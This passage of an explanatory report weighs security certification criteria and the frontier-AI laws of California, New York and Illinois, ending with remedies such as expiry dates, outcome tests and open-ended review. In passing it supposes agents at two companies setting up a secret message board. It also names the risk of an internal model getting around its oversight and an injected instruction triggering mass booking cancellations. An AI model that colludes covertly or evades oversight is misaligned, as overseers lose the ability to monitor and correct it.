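| What would have blocked the attacker | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five controls alone | 108 | 52% |
| Both kinds of control together | 55 | 26% |
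| Other controls alone | 46 | 22% |

Logging and monitoring would have helped in 26 cases and staff education in 23, but neither is among the five controls. Software updates are among the five, but they applied to only 19 cases, and Badva and colleagues found them less prominent than earlier research had. The controls on a list can therefore be sound but wrongly weighted a few years later.

These judgements about what would have worked were made in hindsight. The sample also contains only incidents that happened and leaves out attacks that the controls stopped elsewhere, so the study can't show how much the certificate lowers the risk of a breach.

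The evidence suggests that compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches, but it doesn't show how much of the difference compliance causes. This correlation may be enough for a customer choosing between two suppliers, since a certificate is useful even if it only identifies careful companies. A government that makes everyone comply needs to know how much compliance itself reduces breaches, because once careless companies also have to get the certificate, it no longer separates them from careful ones, and any remaining benefit has to come from the controls. None of these studies covered criteria for AI systems.

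### What three state laws leave undefined

California, New York and Illinois now have laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. The booking company doesn't train such models, so these laws don't apply to it. They are still relevant here because they partly rely on industry practice to define good conduct.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters, the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An analysis for the California State Assembly defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach, stating in the text reproduced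 in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that large developers will need a framework that they review at least once a year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but drops an earlier requirement for outside audits. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

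Illinois has gone furthest by requiring an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies this requirement as the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315), the audits start in 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

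| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demands | A published framework, and a report on each new model | A framework with yearly review, incident reports and disclosure statements | A published framework, incident reports and a yearly independent audit |
| Left open | Which practices have the industry's consensus | What further rules the regulator will make | Which auditing standards apply, and what counts as substantial compliance |
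| Route for updates | Reports from state agencies to the legislature | Rules from a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Recommendations in a yearly state report, from 2029 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected to California's weak process for updates and argued that a federal law should let agencies set standards and enforce them on companies. New York comes closer to this. Its new office has the authority to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

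Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. The change is real, but the auditor will mostly verify a text that the developer wrote. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that no experiment can exchange messages with another, and a second promises only "appropriate isolation". If agents at both companies set up a secret message board, the first developer has clearly broken its promise, but the second can argue that it complied. Developers therefore have a reason to write vaguely. "Industry-consensus best practices" may not prevent this, because so few companies build these models that they largely form the consensus themselves.

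The Act does set a minimum for what a developer must write, since a framework has to address ten subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can compare the two promises and ask why one is so much weaker.

Another gap is that the Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none. The Computer & Communications Industry Association objects that frontier AI has no standard audit method, no recognised class of auditors and no agreement on what counts as evidence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The association represents technology companies, but the objection seems fair. The Act also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying to protect their secrets, so an auditor may later struggle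 to show what a conclusion was based on.

### Expiry dates, exceptions and unplanned time

No single remedy deals with all these problems.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Old criteria and controls that slip | A team can renew a criterion without thinking |
| Criteria tied to named threats | Criteria that protect nothing, and bias towards products | Threats missing from the list |
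| Outcome tests beside control checks | Controls that exist but don't work | Rare events |
| Recorded exceptions | Good designs that fail a standard criterion | Exceptions can become routine |
| Open-ended review | Threats that nobody has listed | It gives no clear pass or fail |

Expiry dates are the easiest industry criteria to introduce. A Cyber Essentials Plus certificate lasts one year, and eWeek's *Verizon* quotes a defence of yearly payment card assessments on the grounds that a temporary tidy-up is better than constant erosion. But if a control fails at a random time and the company tests it once a year, the failure will go unnoticed for six months on average. Monthly testing reduces that to about two weeks. The company could run the simple tests automatically every month and review once a year whether each criterion is still right.

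Naming a threat in each criterion makes that yearly decision easier. If the agent no longer uses Telegram, the team can find and delete the tests for Telegram image links. A criterion that names a threat instead of a design also lets companies counter that threat in different ways, so they are less likely to share the same fault.

An organisation can run outcome tests before an attack happens. Badva and colleagues point out that a list of purely preventive controls depends on somebody being able to identify every necessary control in advance. Recovery doesn't depend on this. The booking company could cancel 500 test bookings on a copy of its system and measure how long staff take to notice, stop the refunds and restore the bookings. The result would be useful whether a real incident was caused by an injected instruction, a badly written query or something nobody had considered.

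Recorded exceptions allow the safe agent without a sandbox to pass, as long as the team explains what protects the system instead. The Illinois law similarly requires the auditor to report material deviations and their rationale. Exceptions can also reveal bad criteria. If seven out of ten systems need the same exception, the owner of the list should probably change the criterion.

Open-ended review is the hardest remedy to fit into a busy schedule, because nobody can predict what it will find. An assessor with five days could reserve one for examining the system without a checklist, preferably before reading the criteria. The Illinois law requires auditors to report whether a developer substantially complied, but it doesn't explicitly require them to look for dangers that neither the law nor the framework mentions. A developer that wants to hear about those dangers will have to include the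 extra work in the auditor's contract.
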